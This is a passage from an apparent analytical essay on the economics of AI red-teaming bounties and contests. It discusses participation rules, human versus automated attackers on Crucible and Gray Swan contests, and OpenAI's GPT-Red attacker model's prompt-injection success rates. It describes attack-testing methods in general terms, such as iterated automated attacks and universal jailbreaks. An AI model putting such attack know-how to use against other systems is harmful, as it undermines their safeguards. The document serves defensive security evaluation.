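| Search effort by each expert | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Total search effort by experts | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| Expected damage by criminals | 8.6 | 12.2 |
| Expected bounty payments | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Sponsor's cost before triage | 13.1 | 14.3 |

Each remaining expert searches 17% harder because there are fewer rivals, but total search still falls by 60%. Bounty payments fall by 2.4 but damage rises by 3.6, so the sponsor is about 1.2 worse off before counting the cost of checking reports.

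The number of reports in the model rises and falls with total search effort. If checking costs the sponsor β for each unit of search effort, the smaller pool saves about 5.6 × β. The sponsor gains from the rule when this saving is more than 1.18, so the threshold is

β = 1.18 / 5.58 ≈ 0.21.

At a β of 0.4 the sponsor saves 2.2 on triage and comes out ahead by about 1.1. At 0.1 it saves less than 0.6 and loses overall. The β at which the sponsor breaks even is higher when a successful attack does more damage. It is 0.12 if the damage to the sponsor is 10, and 0.85 if the damage is 100. The base case assumes damage of 30. A developer whose model could help someone cause great harm should therefore be especially reluctant to deter experts.

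The result changes if the sponsor can reset its bounty. A sponsor that wants fewer reports can lower the bounty, which shrinks the pool and reduces each payment. A higher participation cost also shrinks the pool, but it makes a pool of any given size more expensive to attract. When β is 0.2, the rule change raises the best bounty from 17.3 to 19.7, shrinks the pool from 15 experts to about 6, and raises the sponsor's total cost from 14.6 to 15.0. In the calibrated case, the sponsor does not gain from the rule at any value of β. When β is above about 0.30, the rule makes no difference because the best bounty is too low to attract anyone.

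One exception may matter for red-teaming. If people would take part for reputation alone, the sponsor can't shrink the pool any further by lowering the bounty once it reaches zero. Adding a participation cost can then help if checking submissions is expensive enough.

The model's main weakness is that it includes only reports from experts' genuine searching and no worthless ones. It therefore captures the harm of deterring experts but leaves out the main benefit of deterring spam. Lowering the bounty is also a poor answer to the recent flood of reports, which followed the arrival of better AI tools rather than a rise in rewards. The model also assumes that experts and criminals look for the same flaws. If they mostly look for different ones, losing experts does less harm. The threshold should therefore not be used as a practical cutoff, especially since β has no direct equivalent in dollars.

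Oyama and colleagues offer sponsors a test, which assumes the worst case, that criminals find every flaw the missing experts would have reported. Suppose a new rule saves $200,000 a year in triage and bounties, valid reports of serious flaws fall by three, and each successful attack would cost $50,000. The additional damage is at most $150,000, so the rule has paid for itself. If each attack would cost $1 million, the test is inconclusive. The platform's own statistics can be misleading. In the base case, each remaining expert's chance of being first rises by more than a third, so the platform sees researchers succeed more often even though the sponsor is less safe.

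A filter that removed only bad reports would avoid this trade-off. HackerOne tries to do this with automatic closures, but a filter that wrongly rejects good reports also lowers experts' expected reward. If an expert expects the filter to reject one in ten good reports, their expected reward falls by as much as it would from a 10% cut in the bounty.

### What each rule on automation measures

Contest organisers must also decide whether entrants may use machines to attack. The rules fall roughly into three types.

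| Rule | Example | What the results measure |
|---|---|---|
| People write every attack by hand | Gray Swan, spring 2025 | What skilled people can do without automation |
| A person directs an AI agent | Some scenarios in Gray Swan's late-2025 hacking contest | What a person and an agent can do together |
| Entrants may connect their own programs | Dreadnode's Crucible | What people can do with any tools they can build or afford |

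Gray Swan justified the ban in its spring 2025 contest on grounds of fairness and authenticity, and its general rules also prohibit scripts and bots. A ban limits mass submissions and helps people without programming skills compete. It also makes attempts easier to compare, since each one takes a person a little time. But real attackers aren't bound by the ban, so a model that withstands hand-written attacks may still fail against a program that keeps trying. Organisers can detect a script that submits every second, but not someone who copies an attack from a chatbot and types it in.

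Gray Swan designed its late-2025 contest to measure how much AI helps hackers. Depending on the scenario, entrants worked alone or guided an AI agent, and they had to complete a survey beforehand to qualify for prizes. A fair measurement requires people of similar skill to attempt the same scenarios with and without the agent. If the agent appears only in some scenarios, a higher success rate there may just mean those scenarios were easier.

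Crucible, an open practice site run by the security company Dreadnode, lets users send attacks through a chat window or from their own code, and supplies sample programs. This setup comes closest to real attack conditions, but the results partly reflect who spent the most on computing. One Crucible user made 37,698 attempts, more than a sixth of the total, while the median user made 18.

### How machines compare with people

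Automation seems to help attackers on Crucible. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. Only about one in twenty attempts at a challenge involved automation. People working by hand were sometimes faster on challenges that called for a creative idea.

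The gap probably exaggerates what automation adds. Mulla and colleagues had to infer who was using it, and they began by labelling sessions of ten or fewer requests as manual and those of more than 1,000 as automated. People who gave up after a few tries therefore count mostly as manual failures, and very persistent people as automated. People who can write an attack program may also be better attackers in general. Full automation had a higher success rate (76.9%) than a mixture of automated and manual work (63.1%), but people may have combined the two because their first method failed.

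In December 2025 Gray Swan announced a study with Stanford in which specialised AI agents outperformed most human professionals at penetration testing (trying to break into a computer system with the owner's permission) and cost much less. Gray Swan sells automated testing, so independent replication would be useful, but later results are consistent with the finding.

The strongest of these concern GPT-Red, an AI model that OpenAI trained to attack other AI models. Training rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks and rewarded the models it attacked for resisting them and finishing their tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a test on a copy of the late-2025 contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against the older model GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

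In that comparison, the 13% is probably the success rate of a typical human attack, not the share of scenarios that at least one person could break, because the technical paper, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), describes the results as average success rates. In the original contest, people broke even the most robust model in about a third of its scenarios. A sponsor buys the combined results of a crowd, which are much better than its average attack. Nasr and colleagues (2025) similarly warned that averages over open contests include many beginners, and that an automated attempt costs far less than a human one.

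Much of GPT-Red's advantage also comes from practice against the target. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human average when it had to write one attack without testing it. It did much better when it could try attacks on the target and revise them, and GPT-Red did better still. In a separate test on ten tasks, GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easier ones but stopped making progress on the harder ones. A sponsor without a specialised attacker can therefore still find many routine breaks by letting an ordinary model keep trying.

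Human attacks also go out of date quickly. When OpenAI replayed the contest's human attacks against GPT-5.6, which it had trained partly on GPT-Red's attacks, none worked. GPT-Red still succeeded in those scenarios, but in fewer than 4% of attempts. GPT-5.6 was less robust on kinds of attack and task that Wallace and colleagues had kept out of its training. The share of these attacks it resisted ranged from just over 50% to 89%, which suggests that finding new kinds of attack remains valuable.

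### What human prizes should still buy

If a machine can find a break cheaply, a sponsor should pay a person only for what the person adds. A simple estimate is

value of a human break = value of the break × chance that the machine would have missed it.

Suppose a break is worth $1,000 to the sponsor. A human who finds it adds an expected $100 if an automated attacker had a 90% chance of finding it anyway, and $950 if that chance was 5%.

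A sponsor can apply this most simply by running the automated attacker first, fixing what it finds, and then opening the contest. The late-2025 prompt injection contest paid less than $5 per break. If an automated attacker had already found 90% of those breaks, the same budget could have paid about $46 for each of the rest. The sponsor would probably need to pay that much, because the remaining breaks would be harder to find.

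If the sponsor can't fix the flaws beforehand, it has to refuse payment for breaks that the machine already found. Entrants then have to trust the sponsor not to add their discoveries to the machine's list. The sponsor could publish a cryptographic commitment to that list before the contest opens, which would let entrants check afterwards that nothing was added. The same method would work for a planted flaw.

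Predicting what machines will miss is harder, because difficulty for people is only a rough guide. In the contest that Bozdemir and colleagues studied, 213 of 217 active teams solved the easiest challenge, while only one of the 93 teams with fewer than ten solutions solved the hardest. Prizes for the easiest challenge would pay for almost nothing that a machine couldn't supply, but a machine might also solve the hardest one.

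Wallace and colleagues suggest that people may find scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red misses. An automated attacker needs a stated goal and a way to score success, and someone has to notice that a harm is possible before writing either. A nurse, for example, might see that an apparently harmless answer would endanger a patient. This is a reason to offer prizes for judged reports and for coverage of particular professions and languages, rather than paying for each additional break of a familiar kind.

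GPT-Red also had less training on long conversations, images and requests for forbidden content. OpenAI offers up to $50,000 for universal jailbreaks, which fall into the last category, so GPT-Red's results on prompt injection are not a good reason to cancel those bounties. These gaps may close soon, since OpenAI plans to expand GPT-Red's training in all three areas.

Sponsors have the least reason to pay people when they mainly want a large set of attacks to train their models. OpenAI argues that human red-teaming exercises produce useful examples but not enough volume or variety for training. A few original human attacks may still be very valuable if a machine can produce thousands of variations on them.

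Outside testers are also a check on the developer. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, chose many of the scenarios and then used it to assess its own models, so a blind spot at the company could affect all three steps. OpenAI says it will continue human and third-party red-teaming. To serve as a check, the contest should use testers and judges who don't depend on the developer's choice of scenarios, and it should publish its results even if nobody finds anything.

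Many of the best entrants will use AI. The researchers from Cathedral, for example, will use OpenAI's models to test the company's defences. A contest that permits this could give everyone the same computing budget, so that prizes depend more on judgement about where to search than on spending. It should also count distinct flaws instead of successful attempts, because a program can easily repeat an attack that works.

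A sponsor could keep its prizes up to date by running the best available automated attacker, ineligible for prizes, alongside the people in every round. It would record the share of human breaks that the automated attacker missed for each kind of target. Where that share falls close to zero, the sponsor can use only the automated attacker and spend the prize money on targets where people still find breaks that it misses.
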